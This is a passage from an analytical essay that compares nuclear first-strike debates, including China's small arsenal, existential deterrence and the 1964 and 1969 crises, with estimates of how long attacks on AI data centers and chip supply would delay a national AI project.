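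The Russian reaction was mostly hostile. In *Beyond MAD* (2006), Safranchuk reported that technical experts, including the retired generals Viktor Esin and Vladimir Dvorkin, thought Lieber and Press had underestimated Russia's forces. The former prime minister Yegor Gaidar called their work a provocation that would weaken pro-Western liberals in Russia. Safranchuk did not rule out a real American advantage, but thought no superiority could make a first strike highly likely to prevent all retaliation while thousands of warheads remained deployed.

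### Better accuracy and better sensors

In 2017 Lieber and Press made a broader argument that did not depend on the poor state of Russia's forces. Countries have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as with silos, and by concealing them, as with submarines and mobile missiles. According to Lieber's abstract in *The New Era of Counterforce*, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut concealment. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on the full article, describes these changes as eroding the foundations of nuclear stalemate. Cuts in arsenals add to the problem by leaving an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

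The silo formula supports the part about hardening. If the CEP falls from 100 meters to 50, the exponent rises from 4 to 16 and a working warhead almost always destroys the silo. To restore the old odds, the defender would have to halve the lethal radius, which by the cube rule requires a silo that can withstand about eight times the pressure. Even with perfect accuracy, though, two warheads with 80% reliability destroy a silo 96% of the time, so an attack on 20 silos destroys all of them only 44% of the time. To do better, the attacker needs more missiles or more reliable ones.

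The part about concealment is harder to check because the relevant capabilities are secret and the defender can respond. In 2006, Blair and Chen found no public evidence of a breakthrough in trailing submarines or spotting mobile missiles, and thought that simple countermeasures could offset new sensors. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) includes an objection by Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas that the 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for applying its thesis to American missile submarines. This is a serious gap because those submarines carry much of the US deterrent. The 2017 thesis is therefore much stronger for fixed silos than for well-run submarines, with mobile missiles in between.

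### China's short list of targets

Lieber and Press thought in 2006 that China was even more vulnerable than Russia. The US government estimated that China had 18 intercontinental missiles, all at fixed sites and with one warhead each. China kept the warheads in storage and the missiles unfueled, and fueling took about two hours. Lieber and Press expected an American strike to succeed even if China had put its forces on alert.

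With so few targets, an attacker can make up for random failures by firing more warheads at each one. At the odds in the silo example, four warheads per silo would destroy all 18 missiles about 93% of the time, and six per silo, or 108 warheads, would do so more than 99% of the time. The larger uncertainty would be whether China had only 18 missiles. If there were a one-in-ten chance that American intelligence had missed one, firing extra warheads at the known silos would still leave a one-in-ten chance of Chinese retaliation.

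In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang criticizes analyses that assume perfect American intelligence. Wu describes China's deterrent as resting on "first strike uncertainty", which means that the other side must never feel confident that its attack would completely succeed.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concluded that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured". Wu, a Chinese specialist, thus came close to Lieber and Press's view of the military balance. Lieber and Press expected a country this exposed to feel strong pressure to arm, but Wu inferred that China's standard for an effective deterrent was very low.

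China's record before 2006 fits Wu's reading better. Blair and Chen observed that the nuclear imbalance between China and the United States had been starker than the one between Russia and the United States and had lasted longer, yet it had not produced the arms race or the hair-trigger crises that standard theory predicts. They attributed this to a Chinese belief that nobody can turn nuclear superiority into political power.

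Other Chinese analysts were more worried. Li and Nie (2009) warned that growing American interest in nuclear coercion might force China to leave itself room to develop its forces. According to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), the United States had also moved more of its submarine missiles, with about 1,000 warheads, to Pacific bases much closer to China, shortening their flight times. Li and Nie thought that fairly cheap countermeasures could still protect China's ability to retaliate. China has greatly expanded its nuclear forces since then, which suggests that Lieber and Press were right to expect a response, though it does not prove that China acted out of fear of a disarming strike.

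### Damage limitation

A strike can fail to disarm an enemy and still make its retaliation much weaker, which strategists call damage limitation. For example, the attack on 320 silos that leaves 20 intact removes about 94% of the force, but if each surviving missile has one warhead, the enemy can still hit 20 cities. Whether the capability to limit damage is worth having depends on how bad the remaining attack would be and how trying to acquire it affects relations in the meantime.

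Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, argued that the United States should not try to preserve a damage-limitation capability against China. They thought the attempt would become technologically infeasible as China's arsenal grew, and that it would add nothing to American deterrence, worsen relations with China and make nuclear escalation in a crisis more likely. In a policy brief drawn from the article, Glaser wrote that the United States could meet its most important deterrent needs in the region without this capability, and that pursuing it would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized Chinese launch.

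Green and Long disagreed with Glaser and Fetter about both the feasibility and the value of damage limitation. They thought it was far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter did, even in a long arms race, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy. Much of the technical dispute was about finding mobile missiles. Glaser and Fetter expected Chinese countermeasures to defeat the surveillance systems needed for this. Lieber and Press had argued with their critics over the same problem ten years earlier.

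Green and Long have the easier technical case to make, because limiting damage doesn't require finding every missile. An American president might value a damage-limitation capability highly if a nuclear war had already begun or seemed certain, but it gives much less reason to start one. China can't be sure that the United States will treat starting a war differently from limiting the damage of one. Glaser and Fetter report that Chinese experts reacted with distrust when the United States would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability.

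### How sure a leader would have to be

American war plans illustrate the difference between destroying most of a nuclear force and being willing to rely on destroying all of it. According to Blair and Chen, US planners during the Cold War had to be able to destroy 70 to 90% of Soviet targets in each of several categories, including nuclear forces. An 80% success rate against 320 silos, for example, would leave 64 intact. To meet their standard, the planners had 69 warheads aimed in 1991 at a single radar north of Moscow, which they thought was hard to destroy and well defended. Yet they generally regarded a complete disarming strike as out of reach, and Blair and Chen found no sign that seeking one was deliberate national policy.

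Wirtz thought that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders. Lieber and Press considered this too optimistic. They cited the 1950s, when the United States planned to launch an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent. US leaders believed they would probably escape retaliation at home, and they kept the plan although they were never certain. They changed it in the early 1960s, once they expected part of the Soviet force to survive and destroy several American cities.

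That history shows that officials will plan a disarming strike, and perhaps threaten one, without being certain it would succeed. It is weaker evidence about whether they would launch one, since nobody carried out the plan. The plan was also for a situation in which the Soviet Union was about to start a war, so not attacking could have meant losing Western Europe.

Whether a strike makes sense depends heavily on what the leader expects to happen without one. Suppose that a leader cares only about damage at home, and that retaliation after a failed strike would be as bad as being attacked first. Striking then reduces the expected damage only if the chance of failure is smaller than the chance that the enemy will attack anyway. In peacetime an enemy attack is so unlikely that even a 99% chance of success is probably not good enough. If the leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack has risen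 to 50%, a strike with a 75% chance of success would reduce the expected damage. The required chance of success is lower if even a failed strike would weaken the enemy's retaliation. It is higher if the leader also wants to avoid killing people on the other side. Wirtz cited an estimate that a "limited" US strike on Soviet strategic forces would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people.

Blair and Chen reached much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They thought American leaders would reasonably consider striking first only if they believed a Russian nuclear attack was imminent and unavoidable. But a country's protective measures can create that belief. Lieber and Press warned that if China dispersed or fueled its missiles in a crisis, American observers might think it was preparing to attack. Blair and Chen replied, with Russia in mind, that the balance is more stable once mobile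 missiles are safely dispersed, so the most dangerous period is while the missiles are leaving their bases.

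## Estimating how long a strike would hold back an AI project

A country that loses its missiles in a disarming strike can't build new ones in time to retaliate, but a country that loses its AI data centers can start again, because it still has its engineers, probably has copies of its model weights, and can buy more chips. The useful measure of an attack on data centers is therefore how much it delays the project in reaching a given capability.

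Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens something else the rival values. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, classifies the top rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder as punishment because those rungs include attacks on things other than AI. The lower rungs work by denial, but the denial is temporary if they only delay a project. A government that expects to finish a year late might still go ahead.

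In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney sets six months as the minimum delay that Chinese sabotage of American AI would need to cause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It uses an AI Futures Project estimate that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, which is three times Delaney's minimum. A six-month delay might let a rival that is slightly behind catch up, but it would do little for one that is years behind.

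### How new chips replace lost ones

AI compute is growing so fast that the ordinary flow of new chips can make up for a huge loss within months. Suppose that a country's installed compute triples each year and that the new chips arrive evenly. If it starts with 100 units, it adds 200 over the year. An attack on the first day that destroys 90 units sets it back by 90/200 of a year's deliveries, so it has 100 units again after about five and a half months. In general, the recovery time in years is

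$$t = \frac{f}{g-1}$$

where $f$ is the fraction destroyed and $g$ is the yearly growth factor. The country doesn't have to rebuild the ruined sites for this to happen, as long as the buildings meant for the new chips are intact.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports roughly a tripling in 2025. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a slightly lower figure, 2.6 times in a year. The table shows how recovery time changes with growth and with what happens to deliveries.

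| After losing 90% of installed compute | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|
| Compute was tripling yearly, deliveries continue | 5.4 months |
| Compute was growing 2.6-fold yearly, deliveries continue | 6.8 months |
| Compute was doubling yearly, deliveries continue | 10.8 months |
| Compute was tripling yearly, half the deliveries stop | 10.8 months |
| Compute was tripling yearly, attacker destroys 90% of new chips too | 4.5 years |
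| All deliveries stop | Never |

The 4.5 years assumes that deliveries stay at their first-year rate. If they kept tripling, it would be a little over two years.

After five and a half months the country is back to 100 units, but it would have had 190 without the attack. The missing 90 units matter less as the total grows. If compute keeps tripling, the country would have reached 1,000 units in a little over two years without the attack, and the attack delays that by less than a month.

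Some chips would also survive a strike because they had not been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. A strike on working data centers would have missed the other 4 to 8 million.

Recovering faster than this would be difficult because it would take extra buildings and electricity on top of an expansion that is already straining both. Using a financial model of data centers, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how soon a site starts running affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. Companies therefore already have strong reasons to build as fast as permits and grid connections allow, and they probably couldn't build much faster after an attack. A government could waive the permits, but it would still have to wait for electrical equipment.

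### A model of attacks on compute

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) presents a quantitative model of physical attacks on AI hardware. Delaney mentored the project, and Khoja, one of MAIM's main defenders, gave feedback on it.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. An algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same performance doubles effective compute. The model calculates when a country would reach a chosen level of effective compute that might be enough for superintelligence, with and without an attack. It uses a forecast of global chip growth by the researcher Romeo Dean, data mostly from Epoch AI on the distribution of compute, and the pace of software progress from an AI Futures Project model. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack,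 because the model assumes the United States will have partly cut off Chinese imports, smuggling and renting of chips.

The attacks come in three sizes. The smallest has two versions.

| Scale of attack | What the attacker destroys | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: data centers | 50 to 90% of existing compute, once | Very short |
| Minimal: chip supply | Chip production, but no data centers | At its peak, nearly ten times as long; much less if the attack comes late |
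| Medium | Both of these together | Not much longer at its peak, but holds up better in later attacks |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | The longest |

Overall, a strike is estimated to delay an AI project by roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the estimated delay was at most three years in every scenario.

The first row shows the replacement effect from the illustration above. Attacking chip production delays the project more because most of the compute the project will eventually use doesn't exist yet. This advantage shrinks as the project gets closer to finishing, since by then it has most of the chips it needs. An attack on chip supply therefore works best years in advance, when there is little evidence that superintelligence is coming and few leaders would risk a war over it, and does much less by the time the evidence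 is convincing.

The maximal attack avoids this problem, but it amounts to an open-ended war. The attacker would have to keep hitting new data centers inside a nuclear-armed country for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

### Pooling what survives

A government can also offset its losses by taking the surviving compute from other users and giving it to one lab. In the model, the leading lab gets nine-tenths of the compute that survives and of any built later, and uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the medium attack. After an attack on chip supply alone, the leading lab can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for instance, might backfire by frightening the US government into concentrating the country's chips in one lab.

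Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give a similar result. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and that in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. That is around 870,000 for research. If 16 million were running worldwide and 72% of them were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. Destroying 90% would leave 1.15 million. If nine-tenths of those went to a single lab's research, that lab would have just over a million, more than OpenAI had for research before the attack. With the lower estimate of 12 million running worldwide, it would have about a tenth less than OpenAI had.

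The calculation's assumptions favor the defender. An attacker would target the biggest sites, so the surviving ones would be scattered and have a mix of chips. They would be fine for many small experiments but worse for one enormous training run. Pooling their chips would also take time and cut off service to around a billion users, along with the revenue they bring in.

Pooling a country's remaining chips will probably help less in future, too. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working compute at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. A country whose leading labs already use most of its chips has few left to pool. China would also have few left if it put most of its compute into one national project before the attack.

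### Better software needs fewer chips

A 90% loss leaves a country with a tenth of its chips. How long that delays its AI project depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. But Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six tenfold increases in effective compute during the first year after AI takes over AI research. At that pace, each tenfold increase takes two months.

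Two months is too short an estimate of the delay, because a lab that had just lost 90% of its chips couldn't keep progressing as fast. Its AI researchers and their experiments both need chips to run on. Redwood's figure is also a guess about something nobody has seen. If software progress depends more on hardware than the AI Futures Project's model implies, attacks on compute would cause longer delays than those in the table. Still, faster software progress helps explain why even a huge attack late in the process would delay a project by only a few years.

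Software progress also makes it hard to hold a project back indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would not stop advances that don't depend on big computing clusters at fixed sites. As algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites, they may eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centers. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given model every year, the surviving tenth of a country's chips could do the original job after about three years and four months, even if no new chips arrived.

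Sabotage that ruins a training run without damaging the hardware has another weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* models labs that slow down or pause while their installed compute keeps growing, so a lab that pauses reaches each later capability with more compute than it would have had. Similarly, a sabotaged lab would lose its run but could start the next one with more chips.

### An American strike and a Chinese strike

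The model's results are much worse for China as an attacker than for the United States. A Chinese strike would have to destroy many more targets, with a military less able to fight far from home. If it hit the factories that supply American labs, it would also damage China's own chip supply. The United States would probably strike back at Chinese compute, leaving China further behind. According to the model's write-up, a Chinese first move is almost infeasible. An American strike would have fewer targets, but it would still mean attacking a nuclear power and finding hidden chips.

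Epoch AI's mapping suggests that the American side may be even harder to cripple than the model implies. The write-up puts most of a country's compute at a few dozen sites. The 86 sites on Epoch's September map hold 44% of world compute. Even if all of them were American, they would hold only about 60% of the American total, so destroying 90% would probably mean hitting far more than 86 sites. That number could fall if new compute keeps going into ever larger data centers.

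China would also recover from a strike more slowly than the United States. Its share of world compute has been falling, which means its stock is growing more slowly than the American one. If China's compute doubled each year while America's tripled, China would need about 3.3 years to recover from a 90% loss, compared with about 2.1 years for America.

### Funding, people and cyberattacks

All of these estimates assume that the victim keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost. This is a strong assumption for the United States, where private companies fund most of the construction. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. After the Iranian strikes in the Gulf, PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, warned that trillions of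 dollars of data center investment faced growing security risks. Missile strikes on American data centers would presumably scare investors and insurers far more. If half the planned construction stopped, the recovery time in the illustration would double.

A government that thought its survival was at stake could take over the cost, since countries have spent far more than 3% of GDP on wars. But the US Congress might not approve the money quickly enough. China's government could probably redirect money faster, but money alone would not fix its shortage of chips.

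The model also leaves out cyberattacks and attacks on researchers. Losing key people could slow a project in ways that extra chips would not fix, at least until AI can do their work. Cyber sabotage is more likely than a missile strike, because governments already hack each other routinely, and it may go unnoticed for some time. Delaney points out that a government might not trust its own AI models with sensitive military work if a rival had tampered with them, or merely claimed to have. That would delay the use of a finished system as well as its development. A broader campaign could therefore set a project back by more than three years.

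It is unclear whether an attacker could keep such a campaign going for years. Victims fix the weaknesses that an attack reveals, and Barnett and Scher say the attacker may eventually run out of usable methods. A government whose project had been attacked would also have strong reason to move it underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney notes that this would take a lot of time, effort and money. These preparations would therefore add to the delay, but once finished they would make the next attack harder.

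## How much doubt about retaliation is enough: China's small arsenal and existential deterrence

Even an attack that will probably succeed may not be worth ordering if failure would be bad enough. Nuclear strategists have argued since the 1950s about how small the chance of failure can be and still deter an attacker. China is the best test of their arguments. For about twenty years after its first nuclear test in 1964, it had a modest number of vulnerable weapons, and officials in both superpowers considered attacking it at different times.

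### Existential deterrence and Wohlstetter's objections

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that a very small chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. In a 1969 essay, he argued that political leaders don't think about nuclear war the way analysts do. A leader would see any decision that led to even one hydrogen bomb hitting one of the country's cities as a catastrophic mistake, and the loss of ten cities as worse than anything in history. In 1983 Bundy called this idea existential deterrence, meaning that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation deters, whatever the balance of forces.

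In a 1983 passage that Wu quotes, Bundy assumed that each side had enough survivable weapons that no leader could expect to disarm the other completely. He later came close to dropping this condition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he believed that the threat of nuclear war had deterred leaders constantly, even when one country seemed able to disarm another.

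The political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to new nuclear states in 1981, arguing that the logic restraining the superpowers would restrain other countries too, and that even a small, fairly crude arsenal could protect its owner. The former British defense secretary Denis Healey thought that roughly 5% credibility of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, although America's European allies would need about 95% to feel safe.

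Wohlstetter had rejected much of this in advance. Some military writers inferred that deterrence was secure simply because nuclear war would be uncertain. In the 1959 version of his essay, Wohlstetter replied that they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker can study the defender's weak points and choose to attack when the defender is weakest. Analysts who assumed the defender would get plenty of warning were relying on what Wohlstetter called "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies".

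Wohlstetter also thought people overrated the protection American forces already had. The average bomber flew about 31 hours a month, or 4% of the time, and sometimes without bombs, though many believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. He was also not sure that a few bombs would be unbearable. Modest civil defense might keep the damage from ten of them tolerable, and the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses before.

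Bundy and Wohlstetter therefore disagreed about both how likely any weapons were to get through and how much a leader would mind if a few did.

### American plans to stop the first Chinese bomb

The United States first debated attacking China's nuclear program before China had a bomb, so the debate shows what can restrain an attacker who has no nuclear retaliation to fear.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the US debate over whether to act against China's nuclear program. President Kennedy was keen to act. The head of his arms control agency recalled him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev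 wasn't interested, and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou. By mid-December the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan for conventional air strikes, but it required many flights, which is probably why the Chiefs also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

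Bundy leaned toward action. When a colleague saw no need to overreact, Bundy noted that he was "for it", though he may have meant only more study. Burr and Richelson show that the White House discussions went well beyond the mere talk he described in 1988.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack in an April 1964 study. He warned that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. Destroying the known ones would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and an unprovoked attack would harm the United States diplomatically.

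Robert Johnson didn't think the danger justified accepting these drawbacks. He expected that China would remain cautious and that its bomb wouldn't change the balance of military power in Asia. A bomb that could deter attacks on its territory would have "direct military value" for China, according to a major State Department study from October 1963 quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

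On September 15, 1964, President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. He faced an election within weeks and wanted to avoid a war with China. Ten days later Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again, without success.

The worry about intelligence turned out to be justified. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, probably from a reactor at Baotou. It used enriched uranium instead, so a raid on Baotou alone might well have failed to stop the test. Months after the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first usable material, Robert Johnson said it might be impossible to complete. On October 15, the day before the test, CIA scientists wrote that one could come at any time and would probably come within six to eight months.

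### Soviet threats in 1969

Five years later China had a few nuclear weapons, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from threatening it. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. The Soviet government then offered to negotiate while hinting at a nuclear attack, especially on China's nuclear facilities (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*).

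Chinese leaders dismissed the threats until late August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. China soon agreed to negotiate, but its leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October they had left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so. Negotiations opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, although the two countries took more than a decade to reach a final settlement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

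It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China. A collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2001) shows that some American officials thought an attack was possible. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defense minister had wanted to use nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good. But the Soviet threats and military preparations could have been meant to force China to negotiate.

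The crisis fits poorly with existential deterrence on both sides. China ambushed Soviet troops even though the Soviet Union could have destroyed it, and Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on that decision. China's own weapons do not seem to have worried the Soviet Union much. According to Wu, China had two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles. An H-6 could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way trip, but it had a poor chance of getting past Soviet air defenses. The missiles could reach only a few cities in the Soviet Far East, and crews had to fire them within hours of fueling. A former Soviet military intelligence officer recalled that his side did not fear China's nuclear potential in this period.

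The prospect of a long conventional war seems to have mattered more. In Shevchenko's account, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov said in 1970 that a large nuclear attack on China would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Chinese premier Zhou Enlai had promised in September 1969 that China would resist "to the end", but had not mentioned nuclear retaliation. Gerson concludes that China was using conventional forces to deter a nuclear attack, which reverses the usual arrangement.

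The evidence about Soviet thinking comes largely from later recollections, one of them by a defector. If it is right, a slight chance of retaliation was not enough in 1969.

### When outsiders began to believe in China's deterrent

American opinion of China's arsenal changed within a few years, mainly because of the DF-3, a missile that China deployed from 1971. It could reach targets 2,650 kilometers away and move by road, but it needed a convoy of service trucks and at least four hours of preparation. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence analysts thought that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union.

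Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to reach that view, according to Wu, whose account supplies the details below.

| Period | China's main nuclear forces | Foreign view | Chinese leaders' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–71 | A few bombers and DF-2 missiles | China could not retaliate | China could not retaliate |
| Mid-1970s | About 25 DF-3 missiles | China could retaliate | Still not confident |
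| Mid-1980s | About 110 DF-3s, 8 DF-4s and 2 DF-5s | Probably unchanged | China could retaliate |

They had good reason to be less impressed. In the mid-1970s, very few Chinese missile regiments could launch without help from outside technicians. Every year, after experienced soldiers left, the missile force could not operate its weapons for about six months. It solved that problem around 1980 by training recruits separately, and entered regular combat duty in 1984.

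Outsiders could see missiles arriving but could not easily tell whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed that the crews could. Wu infers from this history that a rival would believe China could retaliate once China had missiles that could reach important targets, move around and hide. Wu calls this threshold surprisingly low, and thinks that each side's overestimation of the other helped to keep the peace.

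This inference is weaker than the dates make it look. The 1974 assessment came from intelligence analysts, and it doesn't show that a president would have held back because of it. By 1974, relations between China and the United States had also improved so much that no American leader had much reason to test the threshold. For the Soviet view, Wu relies on a Russian military expert writing twenty years later.

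### Why a few missiles seemed sufficient in Beijing

China's leaders wanted a small nuclear force from the beginning. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Zhou saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". The next year, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons program, wanted what he called a rudimentary means of striking back.

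Western writers often describe this policy as minimum deterrence, which means relying on a small arsenal judged just large enough to retaliate. A Carnegie Endowment survey treats minimum deterrence as one of several Chinese schools of thought. Another school emphasizes self-defense and combines a limited but effective force with support for disarmament and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise made a small force easier to justify, because a country that plans only to retaliate against cities doesn't need enough warheads to destroy the other side's missiles.

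Scholars disagree about how reliable Chinese leaders thought retaliation had to be. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's arsenal, argues that they thought deterrence depended little on the size, configuration or readiness of a force, so a minimum means of reprisal would be enough. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros call China's strategy "assured retaliation", which suggests a more demanding standard, that enough weapons must survive an attack for China to be sure it can retaliate.

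Wu thinks that China settled for first-strike uncertainty, meaning some chance, rather than a certainty, that an attacker would suffer nuclear retaliation despite striking first. Wu lists four ways to make retaliation certain even after a complete surprise attack. A country can build a great many weapons, keep a very quiet missile submarine at sea, launch missiles from silos as soon as it detects an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. In 2013, when Wu was writing, China did none of these. It stored most warheads away from its missiles in peacetime and counted on having enough warning to bring them together.

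Some of this was necessity, because China's submarines were noisy. But China could have put missiles on alert and chose not to, which is better evidence for Wu's view. Its leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' survival. But China was also trying throughout this period to make its forces harder to destroy, so Fravel and Medeiros may be right about China's aims even if Wu is right about the forces it had. In Wu's later simulation, retaliation against the Soviet Union was far from assured in 1984, the year the missile force entered combat duty.

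Concealment was a cheap way to increase an attacker's doubts. China camouflaged its missile silos, while the superpowers let each other count theirs under arms control treaties. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without evidence that they destroyed any launchers. Wu cautions against applying the Scud experience directly to China, which American intelligence watches much more closely than it watched Iraq.

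China's leaders also judged their force against a particular enemy. According to Zhang, they considered it sufficient in the 1980s, once it could hit back at Soviet cities, and then stopped expanding it and producing material for warheads. The force had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, which by then was nearly an ally. After 2011, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and a large buildup followed.

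### Other reasons why nobody attacked

The United States held back from attacking China mostly because it had little to gain. In the 1960s President Johnson feared a wider war, and after 1971 China was useful against the Soviet Union. Doubt about retaliation does not explain American restraint very well, because for much of this period China had little ability to retaliate. It had no missile that could reach the continental United States until 1981, and only four by 1992. It could threaten American bases in Asia earlier, but not American cities.

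The danger of a conventional war with China fits the Soviet case better, and it also affected American decisions. In November 1964, US Defense Secretary McNamara suggested that China's nuclear facilities would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. When President Johnson escalated that war in 1965, he deliberately avoided actions that could bring China into it.

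Poor intelligence is harder to separate from first-strike uncertainty, because the same ignorance has different effects before and after a country gets the bomb. In 1964, an attack on China might have achieved too little if the attacker didn't know about every site. Once China had missiles, the attacker might have lost a city to a launcher it hadn't found.

China's survival is therefore weak evidence for Bundy's view. It shows that a small force can be enough to deter rivals that have other reasons not to attack, but not that it would have deterred a rival that badly wanted to attack. Wu also rejects the most optimistic view, judging that a new nuclear state below the threshold is in danger because a stronger rival will be tempted to attack before the new state can hide any missiles.

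### A 5% chance of losing a city

Suppose that an attacker thinks it has a 5% chance of losing a city of five million people. The expected loss is

$$0.05 \times 5{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000 \text{ deaths}$$

The 5% might combine several guesses. If there is a 20% chance that one enemy missile survives, a 50% chance that the enemy's leaders order its launch, and a 50% chance that it works and gets through, the result is 5%.

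A leader who considered only expected losses might accept that risk. Suppose leaving the rival alone carries a 2% chance of a later war that would kill 20 million of the leader's own people, an expected loss of 400,000. If the attack would remove that danger, it looks better by 150,000 lives, not counting the people it would kill in the rival country.

Few leaders would find that persuasive, and they would have some good reasons. The country will lose either a whole city or none, so the average loss cannot actually occur, and the country can't repeat the decision until the results even out. The 5% is also a judgment, not a measured frequency like an engine's failure rate. If the true chance could be anything from 1% to 20%, the expected loss could be anything from 50,000 to a million.

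A president who ordered an attack would also be responsible if retaliation destroyed a city, whereas one who waited might never face a war, or might leave it to a successor. Losing a city would do damage beyond the deaths, and some countries would suffer more from it than others. George Rathjens, an American arms control official, argued in 1964 that losing two or three top cities would devastate the United States far more than China.

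These considerations favor Bundy, but leaders can also accept more risk than the average outcome would justify. They may treat a 5% risk as zero, as Soviet officials may have done with China's few weapons in 1969. They may also gamble if they think waiting means certain defeat. Wohlstetter's point about past Soviet losses also applies, since a government that has survived the deaths of millions may think it can bear losing more than one city.

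So no single figure for an unacceptable loss applies to everyone. A U.S. Naval Institute essay (1964) mocked the idea that planners could simply choose such a figure, work out how many weapons would inflict it and add a safety margin. McNamara wanted American forces to be able to kill tens of millions in retaliation, while Bundy would have thought losing one city was enough.

### Why leftover chips do not deter

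First-strike uncertainty deters nuclear attack because any weapons that survive can be used to hit back. If an attack destroys 19 of 20 missiles, the last one can kill millions of people within the hour. A surviving tenth of a country's AI chips, or a hidden copy of its model weights, can help the country recover but cannot be used to punish the attacker at once. A finished system that was extremely good at hacking might be an exception, but only if enough chips survived to run it.

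A saboteur therefore has much less to fear from an incomplete success. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of delaying a rival's project by two years and a 10% chance of doing nothing. The average delay is 1.8 years, and if the victim cannot retaliate in some other way, the worst result is a wasted attack. A leader could then reasonably decide based on the average delay.

Hidden chips and copies can still make sabotage look pointless, as undiscovered sites did in 1964. Robert Johnson thought that a delay of four or five years did not justify attacking China, and in the model described earlier, attacks on AI hardware cause a delay of one to five years. But a government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence within a year might value even a short delay much more than Johnson did.

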